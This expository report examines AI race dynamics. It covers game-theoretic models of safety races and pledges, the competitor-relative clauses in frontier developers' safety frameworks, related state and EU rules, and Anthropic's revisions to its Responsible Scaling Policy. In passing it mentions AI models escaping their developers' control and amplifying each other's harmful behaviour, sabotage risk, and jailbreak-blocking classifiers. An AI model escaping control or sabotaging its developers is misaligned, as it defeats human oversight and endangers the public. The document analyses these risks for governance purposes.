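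The paper's formulas give the following probabilities of disaster for other settings:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams reduces the risk, while extra teams generally raise it. But when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capabilities, adding teams makes a reckless winner less likely. When skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

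These percentages come from a hypothetical contest, but the mechanism is relevant to real promises. Developers advertise what their models can do, so they probably know roughly how their public models compare. A leader that knows its lead is narrow has the strongest reason to cut precautions, even if it would have preferred to take them.

### When rivals can see and respond

Each team in that model chooses its safety level once and cannot react to the others. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from a full pause to maximum speed, and finds that transparency helps.

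In their model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, g. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. What the firms do depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises how dangerous it is to race:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain a permanent slowdown.
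- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and keeping pace with safety are possible equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, keeping pace is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the range between them works much like a stag hunt. In one example, the hazard is 0.9 and the rival always races. A leader that slows down until the rival catches up earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, while a leader that races from the start earns 0.3448. Slowing down alone therefore earns the leader about 1.5% less.

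Secrecy delays a rival's response. If a firm can develop a stronger model internally and reveal it only at deployment, it can build a lead before its rival notices. When the hazard is in the middle range, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if this delay is short enough, but when the hazard is high, they can do so however long the delay is.

The two models reach different conclusions about transparency because firms use the information differently in each. In the one-off race, a team learns how few precautions it can get away with, or how many it can take and still win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival is still holding back and can speed up if it isn't. Verification is therefore more likely to support a promise when it comes with an agreed pace and a credible response to cheating. Publishing a ranking of who is ahead without such an agreement could make matters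 worse.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons why developers go too fast. They compete for commercial leadership, and each bears only part of the danger it creates, since a catastrophe would hit its rivals too. Gan models the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that outperforms the best human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that limits how much computing power each lab uses for research, they take 69 months, and the chance is about 4%.

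If Gan removes the contest first, more than 90% of the gap between those two probabilities disappears. The contest accounts for less of the gap if he removes the shared-danger problem first. Its average share across the two orders is 65%, or 44% if the danger at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

The slower rule achieves much less when one lab follows it alone than when it binds all three, because the other two slow only part of the way. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also expect rivals to slow when one firm credibly commits, but Gan warns that the response depends on how the market divides the prize and may not reinforce the first lab's restraint. He also applies his model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model each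 lab has as much to gain from going faster as it did before.

Gan's results illustrate how the two forces interact but don't measure their real size. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by another group, the AI Futures Project. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that labs would race at the speed he had assumed. If the period lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest reproduces that speed.

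Such models also tend to hold safety work fixed. Gan fixes each lab's safety effort, Fudenberg and Koh fix the rate at which safety advances, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists a similar assumption among its limitations. This makes the models more useful for understanding promises to pause or slow down than promises to test AI models thoroughly or protect their weights, because a company chooses how much effort to put into testing and security.

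### Pledges with penalties attached

The Anh Han and co-authors have modelled safety pledges directly. They start from the race in *To regulate or not* (2019), where two developers choose at each step whether to follow safety precautions, which cost money and take time. A developer that ignores them moves faster by a factor of s but risks a setback that wipes out its gains. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has been doing well rather than calculate their best move.

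When unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, developers learn to be safe without outside pressure if the risk of a setback is above about 78%. Below about 33%, taking the risk is best for each developer and for the group. Between those values, the group would do better if everyone were safe, but developers drift towards unsafe work.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, add a pledge. Before the race, each developer can make a conditional commitment to work safely, which takes effect only if both make it. If a developer pledges and then cheats, its partner or an outside institution imposes a sanction that slows it down. A developer that openly refuses to pledge faces no sanction.

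In the lower part of the conflict zone, the most successful developers pledge, keep their word if their partner pledges too, and punish cheaters. If their partner refuses to pledge, they develop unsafely. At higher risks, developers that always work safely without pledging do best. The pledge also leaves developers free to take small risks that benefit the group, which a blanket penalty on unsafe work would discourage. But if punishing a cheater slows the punisher as much as the cheater, some developers pledge without intending to keep their word.

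Developers choose whether to make these pledges, but once they do, they face penalties for breaking them, and the other side can see whether they have complied. The 2023 White House commitments had neither feature, so the model gives little reason to expect them to hold. The model also assumes that a setback hurts only the developer that took the risk. If an accident could harm the public, fewer of the risks that the model counts as beneficial would actually be beneficial.

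*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence of how people behave in such races. It analysed the choices of 338 participants who played in pairs. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe choices also raised the risk of a setback if the player won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game, points out that unsafe development brought a larger reward in every round whatever the opponent did, and that the setback could come only at the end.

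Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60%, and a player's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the clearest was that players were more likely to choose unsafe development right after their opponent had done so.

The effect that gives the paper its title is weaker. Participants tended to make more unsafe choices when they were behind, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses. Both patterns came from exploratory analysis, and the participants were not running companies. Still, the response to an opponent's last move is what one would expect if people make their own restraint depend on the other side's.

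### Customers, accidents and second place

In most of these models, safety is only a cost, but it can also bring in business. If the promise in the opening illustration brought the company $250 million in profit from cautious customers, the promise's net cost would fall from $400 million to $150 million. The company would then keep its promise even while its rivals advanced.

There are good reasons to expect some reward of this kind. Askell and her co-authors note that in most industries, a company that sells an unsafe product loses sales and reputation and faces lawsuits. They think drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, haven't raced to the bottom on safety because markets, regulation and liability make them bear more of the cost of failure. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a similar penalty in a race model. If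 the public finds out that a developer has ignored precautions, which happens with some probability, nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing from that round.

The reward is probably weaker in AI. Askell and colleagues argue that customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, that many harms fall on people who never bought it, and that the damage from a major disaster could exceed what a company can pay. Their argument is theoretical, with no sales figures to show how much customers would pay for safety. But it fits the White House scores, where companies apparently did the most when disclosure helped them sell. A business customer can check whether a supplier protects its data, so competition probably supports that promise better than a promise to prevent a rare catastrophe.

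An accident at one company could also hurt the whole industry by frightening customers or prompting strict new laws. This gives developers a shared reason to be careful, but it may not make any one of them slow down. In Gan's model, each of three labs counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that when the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect to lose on average by building AGI. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago article that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

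This could help explain why executives who warn about AI keep investing in it, and why some of them ask for regulation. If a law slows every developer at once, each loses less ground to rivals by being cautious. Bueno de Mesquita argues that firms may therefore support common rules out of self-interest as well as public spirit. Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic about shared danger, because in their model greater danger makes mutual restraint easier to sustain. However, the firms in that model can observe each other and respond.

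The models also assume that it pays to be first. Askell and colleagues accept that this may be wrong, since companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. AI development may also have no end point, in which case companies would compete indefinitely to stay ahead. That would still reward speed, but it would give companies that fall behind more chances to recover. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between two countries and uses a variable, W, for the advantage of winning. A country that wins safely gets 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 − W. As W approaches 0, second place is worth almost as much as first, so a country gains almost nothing by taking risks to win.

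A company's decision depends on how large it believes that advantage to be. The Trump administration titled its AI plan "Winning the Race", while *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) denies that the United States and China are in a race or that one would be worth running. If that is right, governments and companies are sacrificing other things for speed they don't need. But a company that wrongly believes second place is worthless will still treat every month of delay as a serious loss, and will be as reluctant to keep a promise that requires delay as it would be if its belief were true.

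## Clauses that let safety rules weaken when rivals weaken theirs

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to let itself lower its safeguards if a rival's dangerous model had weaker ones. According to Fortune (2025), the company would now consider releasing a model that posed a "critical" risk if another lab had already released a similar one. It had previously said it would release nothing above "medium" risk.

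*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief for the London nonprofit GovAI, found that at least six companies referred to rivals' models in their safety frameworks, explicitly or implicitly. The six were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic, which has since replaced its clause. Where such a clause lets a company lower its safeguards, the company's unilateral commitment becomes conditional, because the strength of its safeguards depends partly on what its least careful competitor does.

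### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total risk, and marginal risk is the difference between that total and some baseline. The baseline can be a world without AI models, the models available in 2023, the developer's own previous model or a competitor's model. Competitor-relative marginal risk is the risk a developer's model adds to what rivals' available models already create.

The choice of baseline can decide whether a model looks dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that terrorists have a 0.5% chance per year of building a biological weapon without AI. Company A releases a capable model with no safeguards, and the chance rises to 2%. Company B then releases an equally capable model, also without safeguards, and the chance rises to 2.1%. Measured against a world that already has A's model, B's model adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, but it would have added 1.5 if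 B had released it first.

Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is a sensible measure in general. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so developers find it easier to compare two situations than to estimate the probability of a disaster. European transport regulation similarly requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But they are concerned about using a competitor as the baseline. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Biosecurity research is a closer parallel, since a laboratory may add little risk by working with a virus that several others already study, but those laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight.

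### What each company allows itself

| Company | Version | How rivals' models enter the decision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may lower its safeguards after confirming that a rival's dangerous model lacks comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | It considers rivals' capabilities and safeguards when judging misuse risk, and rivals' security when judging its own |
| Meta | April 2026 | It compares each model with a "reference class" of similar models, both its own and other companies' |
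| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including models whose weights anyone can download |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It asks what a model adds to public research and existing tools, such as internet search |

OpenAI sets the most detailed conditions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, it must first "rigorously confirm" that another frontier developer has developed or released a system with "high" or "critical" capability without comparable safeguards. It can then adjust its own safeguards in that capability area, but only if:

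- it assesses that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment; and
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this claim.

These conditions prevent OpenAI from adjusting its safeguards secretly or lowering them to its rival's level, but they still leave room for a large reduction. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's blocked 50%, OpenAI could drop to 51% and still be the more protective developer. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent that drop, and OpenAI assesses that risk itself.

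Rivals' models can also affect a decision without OpenAI invoking the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" by reviewing rivals' dangerous models and any public evidence of their safeguards. The framework doesn't require rigorous confirmation here, or a public acknowledgement that a rival's conduct lowered the standard. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, though it may summarise or redact it.

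Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Williams and colleagues note that it removed this line in September 2025 but kept the option of adjusting its security if similar public models had weaker protection. The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows comparisons with other models in decisions about both release and security. The company reasons that if other models are similarly capable and "have few mitigations", releasing its own probably adds little misuse risk. It also says that matching the security others apply to comparable models may be enough to protect a model's weights. These provisions don't oblige Google DeepMind to stay ahead of its rivals or to disclose when it has relied on the comparison. The company tightened other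 rules at the same time, tracking some risks earlier and raising its security standard for misuse, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

Meta has abandoned the most permissive test of the five. Its 2025 framework classed a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, two equally dangerous models could both escape the threshold, because an attacker without access to one could use the other. In April 2026, Meta replaced that framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which uses the test of whether a model would "substantially contribute" to such a scenario. A model can meet that test even if a rival's model would too.

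Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new version as "more rigorous", which seems fair for the threshold. But Meta had earlier promised to "stop development and implement the measures" in a table if it could not mitigate a critical risk, and the corresponding sentence now mentions only the measures. In another passage, Meta says it would develop or deploy such a model "when safeguards are defined, implemented, and validated", which still implies waiting. Meta also says it may re-evaluate its safeguards as "industry practices evolve", so rivals' standards could influence its own.

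The Microsoft and Amazon provisions are brief, and neither company says it would lower its safeguards because a rival had. Both make their comparisons earlier, when deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards. That could matter more than an explicit adjustment clause, since a model that never crosses a threshold isn't subject to the rules attached to it.

### Judging somebody else's model

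Before a company lowers its safeguards in response to a rival's conduct, it needs to know that the rival's model has crossed the relevant threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would add little risk. Williams and colleagues point out that the frameworks don't describe how companies make these judgements.

Developers struggle to rate even their own models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded in early August that it could not rule out a critical rating for Astra, then unreleased. OpenAI did not announce that the model met the threshold until 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, after more evaluations. OpenAI had full access to Astra throughout, whereas a competitor would usually have to rely on published benchmarks and company announcements, which may be incomplete, exaggerated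 or impossible to compare. Developers have sometimes collaborated on testing each other's models, but a reckless developer seems the least likely to agree to this.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with AI laws, explains that OpenAI has treated its models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they did. This policy is cautious for OpenAI's own models because it leads to stronger safeguards, but applying it to a rival's model would give OpenAI a reason to weaken its safeguards. OpenAI's adjustment clause guards against this mistake by requiring rigorous confirmation, provided that OpenAI applies the requirement strictly.

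A rival's safeguards are even harder to assess. Companies keep some of them confidential, and an outsider who tests a model's answers may not detect measures that the developer took before release. Two developers can also achieve equal protection with different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that companies appear to lack rigorous ways of evaluating even their own safeguards. As with the zeros in the White House scores, a lack of disclosure doesn't prove that safeguards are missing. But a competitor looking for "public evidence" can easily take it as a sign of weak safeguards, and has a commercial motive to do so.

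Even if both of those judgements are right, the company may add more risk than it expects. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues set out conditions that would have to hold for total risk to stay the same. Attackers would need to know about the rival's unguarded model and be able to switch to it easily. Some may know only the most famous models, or find a downloadable model too difficult to run. The two models must also be no more useful together than either is alone. Williams and colleagues think this last condition is unlikely to hold because models have different strengths, and they cite Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) on how people can misuse combinations of individually safe models.

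The number of people a product harms depends on how many people use it. Suppose a rival releases an unsafe chatbot that seriously harms one user in a million each year. With 10 million users, it harms 10 people a year. If a company with 100 million users relaxes its safeguards to the same level, its chatbot harms another 100. The risk to each user is the same for both products, but the total number of people harmed has risen elevenfold. The same pattern applies to risks such as bad medical advice or encouragement of suicide.

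These clauses may be least suited to loss-of-control risks. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping their developers' control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%. Williams and colleagues worry that escaped models might also exchange code or amplify each other's harmful behaviour. Google DeepMind's framework partly separates these risks from others. It lists rivals' safeguards as a consideration in assessing misuse, but not in assessing deployment safeguards for models that can automate AI research. OpenAI's clause covers every category that OpenAI tracks, including AI self-improvement.

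### Why a careful company might want the clause

The best argument for these provisions applies only to a narrow set of cases. Suppose someone has published the weights of a model that gives competent help with cyberattacks, and attackers know about it and can run it. Nobody can recall the copies. Another developer that blocks the same help in its own model will inconvenience legitimate security researchers and prevent few attacks. It could do more good by spending the money and staff time used for blocking on something else.

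OpenAI makes a version of this argument in its framework, saying that a rival's unguarded release could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". Google DeepMind calls the safety of frontier models a global public good and says that some safeguards have much less social value if other developers don't adopt them. Williams and colleagues think the companies may also want the flexibility to stay competitive, since safeguards take time and money, but neither company says this in its framework.

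In a 2025 report on risk thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, warns that a permanently fixed standard could "handicap development if other actors proceed with less stringent safeguards", and that developers may be unable to sustain one without industry-wide or international rules. If the forum is right, a company without an escape clause could eventually abandon its rule. A clause with published conditions would at least let outsiders see what had changed and why.

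Conditional promises can also discourage rivals from cheating, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but these clauses are poor deterrents. A developer that wants weak safeguards loses little beyond some of its commercial advantage when others weaken theirs, while the public bears much of the extra danger. A rival may also never find out that its behaviour triggered the change, particularly if the company making the change hasn't promised to announce it.

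A company with the option to weaken its safeguards may not use it. OpenAI reports in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it tightened its controls and paused some training after the Hugging Face attack and its preliminary findings about Astra. It says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it did not cite rivals' weaker safeguards as a reason to do less. However, OpenAI had just caused a serious incident, so this is weak evidence of what it would do under competitive pressure alone.

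### Five small steps

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that judging each model by the risk it adds can lead to "risk creep", in which many small increases, each acceptable on its own, add up to a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers release models one after another, and each raises total risk by 5% above the level it finds, the most it allows itself. From a starting level of 100, total risk would reach about 128 after the fifth release.

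| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100.0 | 105.0 | 5.0% |
| Second | 105.0 | 110.3 | 10.3% |
| Third | 110.3 | 115.8 | 15.8% |
| Fourth | 115.8 | 121.6 | 21.6% |
| Fifth | 121.6 | 127.6 | 27.6% |

Total risk has grown by about 28%, although every developer kept to its 5% limit. If they had all measured against the original level, the second release would have broken the rule. The total rises by about 47% if each developer underestimates its increase, adding 8% when it believes it is adding 5%.

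Standards can also collapse suddenly. Suppose four developers each promise strong safeguards unless a rival releases a comparable model without them, and a fifth developer then releases one. All four may relax their rules at once, including any that would have preferred everyone to stay strict. Williams and colleagues describe this as letting the least responsible developer set the baseline for the industry. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival slows the decline, but the rival's standard still determines how far OpenAI can lower its own.

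Courts may not accept the excuse that a rival had already created the danger. Williams and colleagues compare it to the case of a worker who develops mesothelioma after working in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mining company could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some jurisdictions would hold all five liable for failing to protect the worker. An AI developer might be in a particularly weak position if it had identified a risk, introduced safeguards and then removed them because of a competitor, since it could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

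### Slack that needs no competitor

A company can also weaken its safeguards without mentioning a rival, because most of the important standards are qualitative. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "holistic judgment". A forum critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the standard for models with "high" capability "super vague" and said it was unclear what level of assurance would be enough. Google DeepMind says that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" and that its safeguards should balance safety with innovation. Some judgement is unavoidable while the science of testing is young, but when nobody can say exactly what a rule requires, a company under pressure can lower its standard and still believe that it is complying.

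The companies also make these judgements about themselves. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign a model its risk threshold, and either of them can decide whether to approve its deployment. Both companies involve outside experts in some assessments, but neither framework allows an outsider to overrule the company.

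Finally, each company can rewrite its rules. OpenAI called its framework "a living document" when it announced the 2025 revision, and Google DeepMind expects its own to "evolve substantially". In April 2025 OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached critical capability. Sixteen months later, while Astra was being evaluated, it said it "will evolve" the framework. Two weeks after that, it rated Astra critical in an announcement that still linked to the 2025 revision. OpenAI had strengthened many safeguards by then, but it seems to have reached the critical level before publishing the update it had expected to make first.

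### What the law adds

California's SB 53 holds developers to frameworks they write themselves. If a framework contains an adjustment clause, a company that meets the clause's conditions can lower its safeguards without breaking its own rules. The law's ban on misleading statements would have more force against a company that falsely claimed to have confirmed that a rival's safeguards were weak.

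New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 also rely on frameworks that developers write for themselves. Such laws can make promises harder to break or drop quietly, but they don't stop developers from weakening their safeguards unless the laws also set a minimum.

OpenAI has two frameworks, which complicates enforcement. In May 2026, it published its Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as both the framework that SB 53 requires and the public summary of the one it maintains under the EU code of practice. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Only the Preparedness Framework contains the adjustment clause, so it is uncertain whether California could enforce the clause's conditions, such as the promise to acknowledge an adjustment publicly.

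The legal document is stricter in one respect. To judge whether a model helps novices make known biological or chemical weapons, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's careless release in 2026 cannot shift that baseline. OpenAI says it will not deploy the model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and not all of its baselines are fixed. Its lowest tier for cyberattacks includes help "equivalent to publicly available resources", and those resources may grow each time another developer releases a capable model.

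OpenAI also commits to publishing a changelog of material changes to the legal document, with its reasons, within 30 days of an update. That partly answers Zhu's complaint that neither California nor the EU requires companies to list what they changed. The public would still learn of a weaker rule after it had taken effect. OpenAI will present material updates to a board committee for "oversight", but the document doesn't require a regulator's approval.

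The EU code also requires signatories to send updates to the AI Office, and it addresses comparisons between companies more directly, though only in part. According to Williams and colleagues, the code appears to let companies consider openly available models when they set security measures, but it is less clear whether a company could cite a competitor's conduct to justify weaker safeguards against harm from its own model. A regulator could settle the question by fixing the baseline or setting a minimum level of protection, whereas SB 53 leaves both choices to developers.

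## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which included a commitment to pause. Thirteen months later the company added an escape clause that depended on competitors, and in February 2026 it dropped the general promise to pause.

### A narrow exception becomes a broad one

Anthropic grouped the safeguards it would require for increasingly capable models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic (2026) said when announcing version 3.0 of the policy that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it didn't yet know what those models would need.

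In the central sentence of its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build them faster than it could make them safe (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), by the GovAI researchers Williams and Freund, describes the one exception that concerned rivals. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as "a clearly bad actor" moving so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to stop it. A rival that merely cut corners to win customers would not have qualified.

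Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but it had added a broader escape clause in a footnote. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The clause applied only if the rival's actions posed a serious risk to the world, and Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little risk. If it did lower its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger, including the danger from its own models, and to press the US government for regulation. As Williams and Freund point out, the clause made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

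Anthropic also loosened some rules for practical reasons. On its page of policy updates, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Reporting a three-day delay as a lapse suggests that the company took its procedures seriously, but it responded by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work.

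### What ASL-3 protects against

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for some models, mainly to stop people with modest resources and expertise from making chemical or biological weapons. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, check what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous material. Vetted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the safeguards, known as jailbreaks, and uses security controls to make the model's weights harder to steal.

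Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of the policy, believes that Anthropic's models would not have become this resistant to jailbreaks without one like it. The work at this level needed help from busy teams across the company, and a publicly declared goal gave them a reason to cooperate.

In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Previously, the only insiders the standard did not cover were highly sophisticated ones working for a state, but version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor. Karnofsky has since argued that, in the time available, Anthropic could not realistically have stopped technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing weights. He may well be right, but the pause commitment was meant for cases in which Anthropic needed more time.

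### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, is a complete rewrite. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Before the rewrite | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready for a more capable model | Anthropic would pause, subject to the escape clause | Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations that depend on rivals |
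| ASL-3 protections | Required | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by state-level attackers | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| A model that can do an entry-level AI researcher's job | Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Threshold removed |
| Overall assessment of risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months |
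| Future safety work | Safeguards tied to capability thresholds | A Frontier Safety Roadmap with public, non-binding goals |
| A rival with better safeguards | No general promise to match them | A significant effort to match them if the cost is similar or lower |

Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate the work of top research teams, developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that even users backed by powerful states won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends protecting model weights from state-level attackers, with security roughly matching level 4 on a scale devised by RAND, a research institute. But Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

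Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. It weakened its promise to add stronger ones later, when they would presumably cost more.

Anthropic removed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher just as its models were approaching it. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below that threshold, but acknowledged that it was getting harder to be confident and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. The next threshold is much higher, requiring a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In Anthropic's favour, it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for the model to cross the threshold, and the new Risk Reports cover similar topics.

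Those reports also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, if the models pose significant extra risks. If Anthropic proceeds largely because rivals' models are already dangerous, the report must be approved by its board and by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can appoint some of the directors. However, Anthropic has to get an outside review only if a model crosses the new, higher threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information.

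The Roadmap's early results are modest. By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of its goals by launching ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is much easier than making it work, and Anthropic replaced the launch goal with more detailed ones.

### When Anthropic would still delay a model

The remaining promises to delay apply only to what Anthropic calls "highly capable" models, those that cross the higher threshold for automating AI research. Under version 3.0, Anthropic will delay in two situations:

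- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. It will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay until its own protection is at least as good overall, as far as it can tell.

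Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is when the pressure to cut precautions is likely to be strongest. The first can also expire before the safety work is done. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and needs nine months to contain the risk. After six months its lead is gone, and the promise lets it go ahead with three months of work unfinished.

Uncertainty also favours going ahead, because both promises require good evidence about competitors and Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough. A model that helps experts design new biological weapons doesn't trigger either promise unless it can also automate AI research. Anthropic would apply safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 to such a model, but Williams and Freund find it unclear whether the company would pause if it couldn't meet even that standard.

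Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that the company may pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Previously, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" capable attackers. Now it must be able to replace the scarce experts they would otherwise need to recruit. Anthropic said the new wording better reflected the threat it was worried about, but the new threshold also appears harder to meet.

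Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, leaves unchanged Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a clear lead, and adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. The addition is a statement of intent that leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic. The new version also defines "highly capable" more precisely. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

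### Anthropic's reasons

In version 3.0, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If it paused while careless developers continued, it argues, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. In an interview with TIME that Mowshowitz quotes, chief science officer Jared Kaplan said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He added that Anthropic would probably "lose relevance" without making the world safer. He denied that the company was making a U-turn.

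Anthropic gives three further reasons in its announcement. One is that it couldn't tell clearly when a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

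Anthropic had also expected to use its thresholds to persuade governments to act, but federal policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

Finally, some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND describes its highest security level, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, as "currently not possible" and likely to need government help. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

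Karnofsky also argues that the old policy discouraged honesty about risk. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop work, at enormous cost and, in his view, with little public benefit. He felt great pressure to conclude that models were less capable or safeguards stronger than they were. He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to this pressure, but he wanted to remove the incentive. A company should find it easier to report a danger if doing so no longer forces it to stop work.

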